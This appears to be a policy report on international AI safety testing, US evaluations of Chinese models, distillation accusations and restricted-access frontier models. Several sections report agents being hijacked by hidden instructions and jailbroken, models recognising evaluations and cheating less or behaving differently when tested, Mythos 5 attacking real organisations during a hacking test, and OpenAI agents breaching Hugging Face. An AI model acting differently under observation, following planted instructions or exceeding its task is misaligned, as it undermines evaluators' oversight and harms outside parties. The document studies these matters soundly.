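The third round, in 2025, tested agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools such as a file reader or a search function. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands. Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful, such as find a fake passport. Others were harmless jobs with a malicious instruction hidden in a file the agent had to read, or with a trap, such as a password among tweets it was supposed to post. Singapore again ran the main tests, and the other institutes graded the transcripts in their own languages. Kenya also wrote ten fraud tasks, and France and South Korea ran variations.

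The larger of the two models passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller about 23%. Pass rates in the second round had reached about 99% for some combinations of model and risk. That round used different models and tasks, so the drop is only a rough sign that safeguards work less well in agents than in conversation.

Britain led the other strand, on cyberattacks. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) names the EU's AI Office as one of the three members that ran these tests, alongside Britain and Australia. They gave two openly available models 40 professional-level hacking challenges from a test called Cybench and 79 easier tasks from another called Intercode, then changed one setting at a time to see which settings affected the results. Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped with the analysis. The United States does not appear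 among the participants in the second or third round, although the third round used its institute's software for running Cybench.

### Why the same model gets different scores

An institute testing a model makes a series of choices, starting with the prompt. In the pilot's reading-comprehension test, the American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions, and the model scored 82.7 out of 100. It scored 77.5 with Singapore's prompt, which had basic instructions and four examples, and 73.3 with Britain's, which had basic instructions and no examples.

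Translation also adds errors. A translator might change a person's name in the task but not in the tool that looks the person up, so the agent fails for a reason unrelated to safety. Badly designed tools also cause such failures. One simulated search tool did not accept the syntax used on the real GitHub website, but agents kept using it. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in some execution failure.

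Institutes also choose how much text a model may produce, measured in tokens (words or parts of words), and how random its output should be. In the cyber strand, one of the two models hit the limit of 2.5 million tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, but doubling the limit barely helped. The same model did worse when the testers raised the randomness setting, while the other model hardly changed. Neither removing one of the agents' programming tools nor rewording their instructions had a significant effect, although wording may have mattered a good deal in the pilot. A setting that made no difference in one test may therefore still matter in another.

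Human graders are slow, so institutes often use a second AI model to grade the results. In the third round, one automatic grader disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and a smaller one on 23% to 41%. Both were usually more lenient than the humans, but stricter in Mandarin. When an agent's task was to move money from stolen accounts, the automatic graders classed the request as harmless.

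Pass rates also depend on the scoring rule. Human graders marked an agent as failing if it began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, because it had partly complied, but some automatic graders passed it. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or, on some tasks, if it could not work the tools. The larger model's 46% pass rate therefore doesn't mean that it did harm in the other 54% of cases. Seah and colleagues recommend separate pass rates for each type of scenario.

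### One attempt or ten

Two institutes that agree on everything else can still report very different scores if they allow different numbers of attempts. Suppose they give one model the same 100 hacking tasks. The model always solves 40 of them, never solves 20, and has a 20% chance of solving each of the remaining 40 on any attempt. The first institute allows one attempt, while the second allows ten and counts a task as solved if any attempt works. The chance of failing ten independent attempts is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so under the second institute's rule the model has about an 89% chance of solving each of the remaining 40 tasks.

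| Tasks | Chance of success per attempt | Expected to be solved with one attempt | Expected to be solved at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 easy | 100% | 40 | 40 |
| 40 harder | 20% | 8 | 36 |
| 20 impossible | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| All 100 | | 48 | 76 |

The institutes report 48% and 76%. If their governments had agreed to require extra safeguards for any result above 50%, only the second result would require them, though neither institute made a mistake. The lower figure describes a user who needs the task done on the first attempt, while the higher one is more relevant to an attacker who can easily keep trying. Reporting that a test used ten attempts isn't enough either, because an institute that averaged the ten results would still expect 48%.

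In the cyber strand, one model solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on between one and nine of its ten attempts. Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded would therefore put the model's score 6 to 51 percentage points above its average across attempts.

### What a common method can settle

If two governments disagree because their institutes used different settings, comparing code and logs can resolve the dispute, as it did for Singapore. The network's members agree on much of what this requires. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists their shared recommendations that evaluators state their objective beforehand, report uncertainty, check transcripts for faults and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test.

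The July 2026 guidance covers existing automated tests. The Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) lists what the guidance leaves out: building new tests, interpreting results, testing agents, measuring what models tend to do, and studying how much a model helps people with a task. The last of these would show whether a model makes it easier for a novice to build a biological weapon. After 20 months, the network had written common guidance for the simplest tests and planned to cover agents next.

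Canada's institute argued for maximum transparency but would still withhold sensitive details of chemical, biological and cyber tests, because publishing them could help an attacker or put the test answers into models' training data. This is sensible, but it means outsiders will have the most trouble checking results about the most serious dangers.

No testing method can establish how much risk is acceptable. Two governments may agree that an agent passes 46% of its safety tests and still disagree on whether companies should sell it, because one worries more about fraud and the other about losing business. Such judgements also partly determine the pass rate. For example, the institutes had to discuss whether it is wrong for an agent to send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to first identify the decision a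 test will inform and the results that would change it. If governments did this together, they would discover their disagreements about risk before either had a result to defend.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators also need models to behave in a test as they would in use, which is becoming harder to assume. The agents in the third round occasionally wrote that they were in a simulation. In English, the graders noticed this at least twice in one model and five times in the other. By December 2026 it was far more common. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some were weakening faster than they had expected. In one test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered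 whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported both findings the next day in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

Anthropic itself reports that awareness of a test appears to influence what Mythos 5.2 does in 43% of test transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. The British figure is higher partly because it measures something else. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little idea of whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

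A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly reduce cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice told Anthropic's Fable 5.2 that its task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which it cheated fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice spent a couple of days on the work, used a single test environment, and calls it very tentative. Awareness of being tested can also make behaviour worse. A post on the Alignment Forum, *models may behave worse when eval aware*, describes Gemini treating artificial settings as puzzles to solve by unconventional means, or as simulations without consequences.

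An accident in July 2026 showed how hard it is to interpret such reasoning. Britain's institute gave an earlier model, Mythos 5, a hacking exercise with access to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions that affected real people and organisations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in repeat tests the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to take bad behaviour in a test seriously even if the model believes it is in a simulation.

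Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of safety when a model can recognise that it is being tested. Suppose a government thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that a safe model always passes its test. If an unsafe model passes 20% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the model is safe to 1/(1 + 0.2), or 83%. If an unsafe model usually recognises the test and passes 90% of the time, a pass raises the probability to only 53%. Good test results therefore do less to reassure a rival government than they did when models rarely recognised tests. Alarming results are more reliable, at least for abilities, because a model that breaks into a practice network has shown that it can, whether or not it recognises the test.

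According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagreed over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the tests. The two work closely together, and governments that suspect each other's motives would find it even harder to agree. More realistic tests may help, and UK AISI has built a tool that imitates the conditions of real use.

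### A small group without China

The pilot is the best argument for keeping the network small and limited to friendly governments. Singapore's error was found because three teams met every week and shared their code and logs. Rival governments would worry about what such files reveal, and might treat a wrong score as deliberate. Even with friendly members, the first guidance took until July 2026, and members with sharply opposed interests would probably have taken longer.

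The objection is that the results matter most to governments that do not already trust each other. China has several frontier developers, and their models present the same difficulties. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports Neo Research's finding that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also detect when they are being evaluated. The network could test such models without China's help whenever their developers publish them, and the United States has done so on its own. But the Chinese government has little reason to accept a score from a group that includes the United States and excludes China.

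American participation is uncertain as well. The United States helped lead the pilot but did not join the two larger exercises. Technical contact continues, and UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) names the American Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence among the authorities UK AISI works with. Still, neither of the two countries that build most frontier models took part in the network's only joint tests of agents.

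A small group can reasonably work out testing methods that other countries use without joining. Chinese testers and the network could each apply the published guidance to the same openly available model and release their logs. Both sides could then investigate any difference in the scores with the kind of checking that corrected Singapore's result, without revealing a secret model. This would not help with unreleased models, which only their developers and a few governments can test.

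## American claims about Chinese AI models and the replies

The United States did not take part in the network's two larger testing exercises, but its institute has published evaluations of Chinese models since September 2025. Most of those models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so other countries can check much of the institute's work. The US government has also accused Chinese companies of copying American models, and its treasury secretary has said that attackers use Chinese ones, but outsiders can check far less of either claim.

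### The 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

The American institute, part of NIST, was then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under a White House plan, it had to evaluate Chinese frontier models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), some public and some private.

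The best American model beat DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking. One American model performed about as well as V3.1 across 13 benchmarks and cost 35% less on average.

The security results were worse for DeepSeek. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely as agents running on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions hidden in material they had to read, an attack known as hijacking. In a simulated environment, the hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When the testers used a common jailbreak, wording that gets around a model's safeguards, R1-0528 answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

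CAISI also asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that the rates for DeepSeek's models were 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

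Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". No benchmark could show that, and his claim would also mean that a German company should not buy from OpenAI.

### Later results were more mixed

In December 2025 CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model at its release but trailed GPT-5 and Opus 4 at hacking and software tasks. Its answers matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, so how censored a model appears can depend on the language of the test.

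Two of the complaints about DeepSeek did not apply to newer models. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that publicly known hijacking attacks never succeeded against GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 resisted CAISI's custom attacks less well than closed American models, but better than other open-weight models.

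GLM-5.2's safeguards were inconsistent. It refused most hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But when CAISI simply asked it to write code to exploit a software flaw, in ten separate tasks, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did.

UK AISI joined CAISI for the next evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which tested Moonshot's newest model on a simulated attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders. On 41 tasks built from real flaws in the Chrome browser's software, it never managed to run code of its choice on the target. The most capable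 models did so on 20 tasks on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

### What a Chinese laboratory could repeat

CAISI downloaded V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, ran them on its own servers with the developers' recommended settings, and reproduced some of the developers' published scores to rule out errors. A Chinese laboratory could run the same models on the public benchmarks and publish any results that contradict CAISI's. UK AISI has run separate cyber tests on both models. Small differences between tests are normal. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on the Chrome tasks in CAISI's report and 24% in the joint assessment later that month.

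The results for the American models are harder to reproduce. CAISI measured maximum ability using versions of the closed American models with some safeguards switched off, which the public cannot get. Some of its tests are also secret, so a rival cannot check those results independently.

The choice of tests matters a great deal. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about two months behind the American frontier, while CAISI's put it about eight months behind. These are some of CAISI's scores for V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5:

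| Test | Subject | Are the tasks public? | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Yes | 96% | 96% | 0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | Yes | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | Yes | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| PortBench | Software | No | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | Only to a few outsiders | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | Yes | 71% | 32% (estimated) | 39 |

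In software engineering, the gap is 7 points on the public test and 34 on the secret one. That would make sense if V4 Pro had trained on the public tasks or similar ones. But the widest gap is in hacking, where the tasks are public, so such training can't be the whole explanation. V4 Pro may be worse at long tasks with many steps. The mathematics test is too easy to separate the two models.

CAISI uses a method from school examinations to combine the scores. Each AI model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)). On CAISI's published scale, GPT-5.5 scores 1260 and V4 Pro scores 800. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead multiplies them by about 14. On a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance. The American model that CAISI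 identifies as having a score close to V4 Pro's is GPT-5, which was released eight months before V4 Pro.

The overall score gives equal weight to five subjects, so hacking counts as much as mathematics. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, which counters the suspicion that it picked tests DeepSeek would fail. But another government could reasonably choose different weights and get a smaller gap.

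To compare safeguards, CAISI tested American models as the public gets them, including any extra filters their developers run, but tested the Chinese models without added filters, as they would be if someone downloaded them. Testing without filters is right for open-weight use, where a determined user can remove the safeguards anyway, but CAISI acknowledges that Z.ai's own online service might give different results.

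CAISI's independence is also open to question. In August 2026, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked Lutnick about press reports that the White House had ousted two CAISI directors and blocked the institute from publishing assessments. He also asked why CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on political content. Foreign readers have less reason to trust an institute if its government decides which results it publishes, even if those results are sound.

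### The accusation of copying

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It is common in AI research, and the US agencies call it legitimate and useful, according to *China-based AI Firms Distilling U.S. AI Companies* (gHale, 2026). American companies object when competitors do it at scale in breach of their terms of use.

In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions, according to Just Security. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, repeated the charge in an April memo, reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China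 of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). PC Gamer reports that the Chinese embassy called the charge "pure slander".

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of what they were doing, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The advisory was unusually detailed, alleging for instance that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. It also said that DeepSeek's well-known claim to have trained a model for $5.6 million left out the cost of data obtained by distillation, according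 to Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

The next day, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026) gives a fuller version of her remarks, in which she credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation and said the two countries should work together more. Her quoted remarks do not address any particular account, model or company. George Chen of the Asia Group, an American advisory firm, said China sees Washington's "zero sum" thinking as the main problem, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). CyberScoop notes that American developers also face lawsuits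 for training on copyrighted work without permission, which makes their complaint look selective but does not affect whether it is true.

### What distillation leaves behind

Most of the evidence is in the records of the company whose model was copied. Anthropic's figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so individual accounts may not look suspicious. Investigators would look for signs of coordination, such as shared payment details, near-identical prompts, or many accounts switching to a new route at the same time. The advisory described operators who changed routes automatically when a provider blocked them and bought access through resellers that hid their identity.

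MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges, according to Mahmood, who testified to the House committee in April, which leaves roughly 3 million for DeepSeek and Moonshot together. Mahmood also wrote that DeepSeek's first efforts probably used a few accounts to produce a few thousand samples. That may have been enough to teach a model a useful style of reasoning, but the term "industrial-scale" describes MiniMax's activity better than DeepSeek's first efforts.

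A model's answers can also hint that it was copied from another model. DeepSeek's V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT, which anyone can check by downloading V3 and asking it. But the internet contains a lot of text written by ChatGPT, so a model trained on ordinary web pages might make the same mistake.

The advisory lists names, target models, access routes and rough volumes, but an outsider can't connect a fraudulent account to a Moonshot employee without the American companies' records. The claim about the Chinese government is even harder to check. CyberScoop reports that the agencies thought Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it, and that they treated its scale as a sign that it was part of industrial policy. Scale is decent evidence that a company organised the work, but weaker evidence of what officials knew. Any better evidence is presumably secret, because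 releasing it could expose an intelligence source.

The agencies also claimed that distillation was the "core" of these companies' development strategy. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the published figures do not measure how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI. Measuring that would require the companies' training records, so the agencies cannot prove the claim with their own data, and the companies could refute it only by revealing how they build their models.

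The belief that China distils American models shapes American policy whether or not the evidence fully supports it, according to an expert quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that distillation lets China keep the gains from each generation of American models just as AI begins to speed up AI research. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more optimistic, saying that China can "never get ahead" because it distils American models.

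### Claims about cyberattacks

On 20 November 2026 Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were using. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions no specific model, attack or victim to support his claim.

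There is good evidence that such attacks are possible. Security researchers warned in June that GLM-5.2 made advanced hacking cheaper and easier to obtain, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), and tests of Kimi K3 suggest that it could break into a small, poorly defended network once given a way in. Neither finding shows that the models have been used in such attacks. About 700 OpenAI agents carried out one of the worst known incidents of the year, the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Open-weight models helped the defenders, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

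Bessent may well be right, because a capable model that is free to download would appeal to criminals. But open-weight models leave no central record of their use. When an attacker runs GLM-5.2 on a private server, Z.ai cannot see it and so cannot confirm or deny the claim. Proof would have to come from the victim's systems or from a seized server that held the model and its transcripts. Bessent also made the claim while arguing for an American lead, and a listener in Beijing would discount it for the reason Fearon gives, that the speaker had something to gain.

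### What might have persuaded China

The test results need the least additional work. CAISI could release its transcripts and publish secret tests such as PortBench once it had finished using them. It could also let a Chinese laboratory propose half of the benchmarks before either side had run a model. That would leave China less room to blame the choice of tests, even if it still disliked the results. CAISI could also easily drop the word "adversary".

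Evidence of distillation is harder to share, because account records contain customers' data and show how a company detects fraud. A test with planted answers could avoid some of this problem. Anthropic could give suspected accounts, and no others, odd but harmless answers to 30 obscure questions, then leave a sealed list of the questions and answers with a neutral party until the next Chinese model is released. If a model that had never seen the planted answers had a 1% chance of giving each one, it would have about a 1 in 86,000 chance of giving five or more. Chinese testers could open the list and ask the downloaded model the questions themselves, without trusting anyone's logs.

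The result would still not show who collected the answers, since a reseller might have passed them on. A company that expected the trick could also filter its data, and the advisory said operators already checked whether American providers had altered their models' behaviour. The result also would not reveal anything about the Chinese government. The agencies might have persuaded more people by publishing the claim about the companies separately, so that China could not dismiss both claims by rejecting the weaker one.

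For cyberattacks, the useful evidence would be technical details of a particular incident, sent privately to Chinese officials who could investigate it. The two governments have discussed a channel for such warnings.

### Where their rules already overlap

Despite the dispute, there is a fair amount of agreement about what to test for. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an essay republished by GCSP, a Geneva security institute, finds four dangers on many governments' lists: cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control. The essay promotes a proposed global compact, so it may overstate the agreement.

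The two countries also set similar thresholds for extra scrutiny. A framework from TC260, a Chinese standards committee, has a separate tier for models trained with around 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress would set a comparable threshold. Distillation makes any such threshold less reliable, because a model trained on a stronger model's outputs may gain dangerous abilities with much less computation. The essay therefore recommends also considering the abilities a model has demonstrated.

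China and the United States both have some form of testing before release. Shanghai AI Laboratory, working with the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, requires tests for extreme risks before a model comes out, while the American framework is voluntary and focuses on cybersecurity. Chinese frameworks require rapid reporting of serious incidents. In the United States, this requirement comes from state laws, including California's and New York's, and New York's sets a window of about 72 hours. None of these rules requires either country to share its results with the other.

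Companies are also borrowing safety measures from each other. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it held back the weights for about two weeks to complete security checks. According to Baptista and Chen, it planned to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users, much as Anthropic had limited access to Mythos. Once the weights were public, however, users could run the model on their own machines and remove its safeguards.

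## Evidence held by companies and a few governments

When Anthropic limited access to Mythos, it also limited who could study the model. Anyone could download GLM-5.2 and repeat much of CAISI's testing, but a government that doubted Anthropic's claims about Mythos had to rely on the company or on someone it had given access. Two later events in 2026 raised similar problems. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and by December, OpenAI and Anthropic had privately told the US government about weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet.

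### Who could test Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The company gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. The first members were a few major technology companies, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. After consulting the US government and others, Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations that could meet its security requirements, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

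The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got early access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. AISI had run the same kinds of hacking tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with older models. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes Mythos as a step up. Mythos solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges and took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. No model had previously completed all 32 steps of that attack, but the network had no active defenders or security monitoring.

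In May, UK AISI tested a newer version, which took over the network in six of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would get at least six about 18% of the time. The newer version also completed a second simulation in three of ten attempts, which is stronger evidence because no model had completed it before.

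Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in June and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that it was unclear how much better it was at finding them. Glasswing's partners reported far more flaws than before, but they had also spent far more on looking, and an older model would also have found more flaws with a bigger budget. Giving Mythos and an older model the same code and budget would separate the effect of the model from that of the budget, but outsiders could not run this comparison because they had no access to Mythos.

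UK AISI published its results, so any government could read them, but few could repeat the tests. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped" and complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology company, objected that Anthropic had not published its criteria for membership of the programme, so government agencies outside it had no published way to join.

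In June the US government restricted access further by ordering Anthropic to stop supplying certain advanced models to foreign users without a licence, Techzine reported. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from public use and halted the rollout of Mythos 5, although some Glasswing members kept Mythos Preview. According to the list of updates in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company later restored Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations with the government's approval. UK AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July, so a close ally could still get access, but other governments could no longer rely on the company's agreement alone.

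Also in June, the Five Eyes (the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning about AI and cyberattacks. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. The warning named no AI company. Governments outside the partnership could use it to prepare only if they trusted the five intelligence services behind it.

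The evidence also goes out of date quickly. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The first estimate implies nearly threefold growth in a year and the second nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend. A government that receives test results a year late may be preparing for much weaker models than the ones attackers have.

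### The Hugging Face intrusion

Restricting who can use a model doesn't prevent accidents inside the company that built it. The July attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own agents. Fortune (2026) gives the dates of the attack, and *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI came to recognise it. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) tracks the later corrections.

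| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 to 13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is responsible; OpenAI, also unaware, contacts it about the news |
| 19 July | OpenAI discovers an attack on one of its own internal systems and starts revoking the affected credentials |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, learns that it already has, and realises that the two incidents are the same |
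| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical reconstruction |
| 30 July | Hugging Face corrects its account of the outside parties involved |
| 26 August | OpenAI reports that it could have reacted sooner |

Hugging Face's first notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), described unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials. The company was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data, and had found no sign of tampering with its public models. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

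No AI treaty required the United States to notify other countries, whereas a 1986 convention requires governments to warn others if radiation from a nuclear accident might cross a border. Foreign officials could read the companies' public blog posts, but these omitted a good deal. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, executives at other AI companies were demanding more details (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). OpenAI admitted a month later that it had been slow (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

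A duty to notify would have had limited effect at first, because OpenAI took 11 days from the start of the attack to recognise it as its own. A 72-hour reporting period like the one in New York's law would probably have started around 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

Both companies are American, and they settled the question of blame by talking to each other. If the agents had broken into a Chinese platform instead, officials in Beijing could have traced the attack to an American AI company without being able to tell whether it was an accident or a US government operation. For 11 days, the US government could not have given them an honest explanation, because OpenAI didn't have one. The two governments have discussed a direct line, but it would help only once the company knew what had happened.

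### Weaknesses in encryption

Anthropic had published some of its earlier discoveries about encryption. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use. On 30 November the company published research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some newer encryption. The attack described in that research would need a quantum computer far larger than any that exists.

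Two days later the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. In its release, reproduced in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), the agency said AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It named neither the companies nor the algorithms. In a separate statement, quoted in YAC News' *NSA tells national security system operators to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately* (2026), the NSA and two other agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

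On 5 December the companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, identified themselves in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the US government. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so an ordinary software patch cannot remove them, but they do not affect the American post-quantum standards. The companies restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose.

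Britain learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. He declined to name the algorithms and said that questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA" (Martin, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, 2026). Cloudflare, an American internet company, also got a briefing. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two common kinds of encryption. Germany's cybersecurity agency issued a call similar to the NSA's on 3 December (Teraz.sk, *BSI vyzval na posilnenie šifrovania údajov pre obavy z vývoja AI*, 2026). The call does not show whether the United States had given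 the agency the details.

The secrecy caused confusion. The NSA's warning came so soon after Anthropic's lattice paper that readers could not tell whether the two were connected, and Whitehouse had to explain that they were not. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets before the government and the companies coordinated their statements.

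A government that has not been briefed can still learn something from what better-informed parties do. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their systems to post-quantum encryption several years from now, but brought the date forward to the first half of 2027. Moving early is expensive, so it is more convincing than a warning alone. Britain, however, kept its 2030 deadline for its highest-priority systems, which Whitehouse said some people had wrongly treated as optional. The companies may know more than Britain does, or may find it easier to change their systems quickly.

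### Why a willing government may be unable to share

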